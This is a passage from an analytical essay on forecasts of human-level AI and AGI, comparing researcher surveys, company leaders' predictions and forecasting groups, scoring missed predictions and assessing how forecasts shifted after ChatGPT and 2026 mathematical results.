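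Researchers have taken this argument seriously. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. But they gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after HLMI. They seem to have accepted the feedback loop in principle but expected it to work slowly. The need for experiments, computing power and factories could limit the speed-up even if AI did the thinking.

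### Selection, incentives and access

Company leaders have an incentive to give early dates, since the prospect of AGI attracts investors and staff. That incentive is a good reason to want better evidence, but it can't explain all the early forecasts. At the end of 2011, before Google bought DeepMind, Legg wrote in a blog post that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged at around 2028, and he has not moved it earlier since.

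In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing the technology down, which would cost their employers money. Signing such a statement does little to raise a company's share price, although it may improve the reputation of people known for taking the technology seriously.

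Selection affects every group's forecasts, but it isn't evidence of which group is right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, fill in an AI Digest survey or write a scenario about it. Academics who have watched earlier predictions fail may favor later dates, and a cautious, distant date carries little risk to their reputation.

Access to unreleased models should help forecasters, especially when they are forecasting a year or two ahead. It didn't help OpenAI's staff much with the Navier–Stokes problem. A week before their model solved it, they did not expect it to. They underestimated the model, so this case doesn't support the idea that insiders are always too optimistic.

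Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Even if AGI took three times as long as the two to three years Hassabis forecast, it would arrive between 2032 and 2035, well before the LEAP panel's date.

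The rule comes from short-term forecasts and may not apply to AGI. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He does report his own errors, including his estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

### The case for later dates

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of 475 researchers considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites this survey and François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI benchmark, who argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

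The survey answer is compatible with an early date. A researcher could have been right that scaling alone was insufficient and still have been surprised by how soon other improvements came. The systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 relied on long reasoning and large teams of agents, which were much less developed at the time of the survey. The stronger claim, that language models can't produce new ideas, has held up poorly. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy".

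The best sceptical argument in 2026 is that AI still lacks some abilities, and the date when it can do "everything" depends on the last one to arrive. In METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks requiring judgment, and none of the six leading models that Hong tried on Epoch AI's own work met the standard expected of an employee. If AGI requires ten separate abilities, and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all ten by then is 35%.

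Those who expect AGI soon would reply that the abilities are not independent, because a better general model improves many of them together and an AI that does research could work on the rest. This argument is reasonable for judgment and long projects, where models have been improving, but weaker for physical work, where data is scarce and experiments take time. Someone can therefore consistently expect AGI as LEAP defines it around 2030 and HLMI, which also requires robots, a decade or more later.

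Voss's headline is also an example of how easily a forecast can be reported after the forecaster's views have changed. The October 2026 article described Kokotajlo's move to 2034 for AGI, which dated from January. By October he had twice moved his forecasts for the Automated Coder to earlier dates.

### Forecasts since the mathematical results

LEAP's experts gave their dates four months before an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports older forecasts, from the 2024 round of a survey of researchers. Todd dates the answers to December 2024, 21 months before the Navier–Stokes solution, and says the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem until around 2054.

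Most forecasters who have given dates since September have moved them earlier. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These are small groups that already expected rapid progress, so their changes don't show how much ordinary researchers have changed their forecasts.

A survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This could be because they expect AI to match people sooner, but they may also be worried about misuse or accidents with existing models, so their views on policy are a poor guide to the dates they expect.

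### What can already be scored

The oldest forecasts of human-level AI were too early. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, described in 1973. Of the 62 answers listed, 18 gave a date within 20 years for computing at the level of an adult human, and another 19 gave a date 20 to 50 years away. About 60% of the answers therefore wrongly implied a date no later than 2022.

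Experts were less optimistic by 2006, when participants at a conference marking 50 years of AI were asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 23 of 123 chose a date within 50 years, while 50 chose a later date and 50 chose "never". Michie's poll, taken just before a period of disappointment and funding cuts, had different questions and participants, but the change suggests that experts' long-range forecasts partly follow the mood of the field.

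Two more recent dates have also passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their stricter version a 10% chance by 2025. Neither arrived by its date, an outcome that each forecast had given a 90% chance. A forecast of 1% would have given that outcome a 99% chance, which is only 1.1 times as high, so the passing of these dates provides almost no evidence about the later ones.

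Confident predictions are easier to score. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as missed. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Another miss was the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic reported that level for its own code in September 2026, so a forecast can miss its deadline and still be close.

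Other recent forecasts will be difficult to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report graded its previous ten predictions strictly, finding two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Without a definition, nobody can grade the AGI prediction as strictly.

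The end of 2027 will be a more useful test. The AI Futures Project's range centers on a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by then, while LEAP's figures imply a chance of less than 5% for its own version of this milestone. If such a system arrives by then, the evidence will favor the AI Futures Project by more than ten to one. If nothing like it arrives, it will favor LEAP by only about two to one, because the AI Futures Project also gave that outcome about a 50% chance.

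### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the surveys, and good forecasters should revise their forecasts after important news, so these large changes don't necessarily mean the forecasts are worthless.

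The change looks smaller when expressed as a probability. A simple curve fitted to the 2022 forecast gives about a 37% chance of HLMI by 2047. A year later, the forecast was 50%. The odds therefore rose from about 0.59 to 1, a factor of 1.7. To justify that rise, the new language models needed to be only 1.7 times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2047 as in one where it arrives later. The curve rises slowly in those years, so a small increase in probability moves the 50% date by many years.

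The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of about 35%. The respondents therefore reacted consistently to the news, even though their two dates were inconsistent with each other. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

There is also a mathematical test for overreaction. If a forecaster uses evidence properly, the squared changes in a probability that starts at *p* should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. Starting from 37%, the expected total is 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.233. A move of 13 percentage points contributes 0.017, about 7% of that total, in about 5% of the time until 2047. This is slightly faster than an even pace, but unremarkable after a major breakthrough.

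Underreaction is a more serious possibility. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047 stayed at about 37% or 38%. Six years without HLMI would alone have lowered it to about 32%, so progress in those years did raise their estimate, but much less than ChatGPT did. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, says the speed of AI progress surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Someone who is surprised this regularly should expect it to happen again and move their forecast further now.

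For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, which gives some evidence of how individual researchers changed their minds. The date by which the group gave AI a 50% chance of matching people at everything moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The 2023 shift was significant and came from a much larger sample, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

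The AI Futures Project has a better record of revising its forecasts in both directions. It pushed its dates back during 2025, when progress was slower than in its scenario, and brought them forward three times in 2026. This is a good sign, though it doesn't show that the latest date is right.
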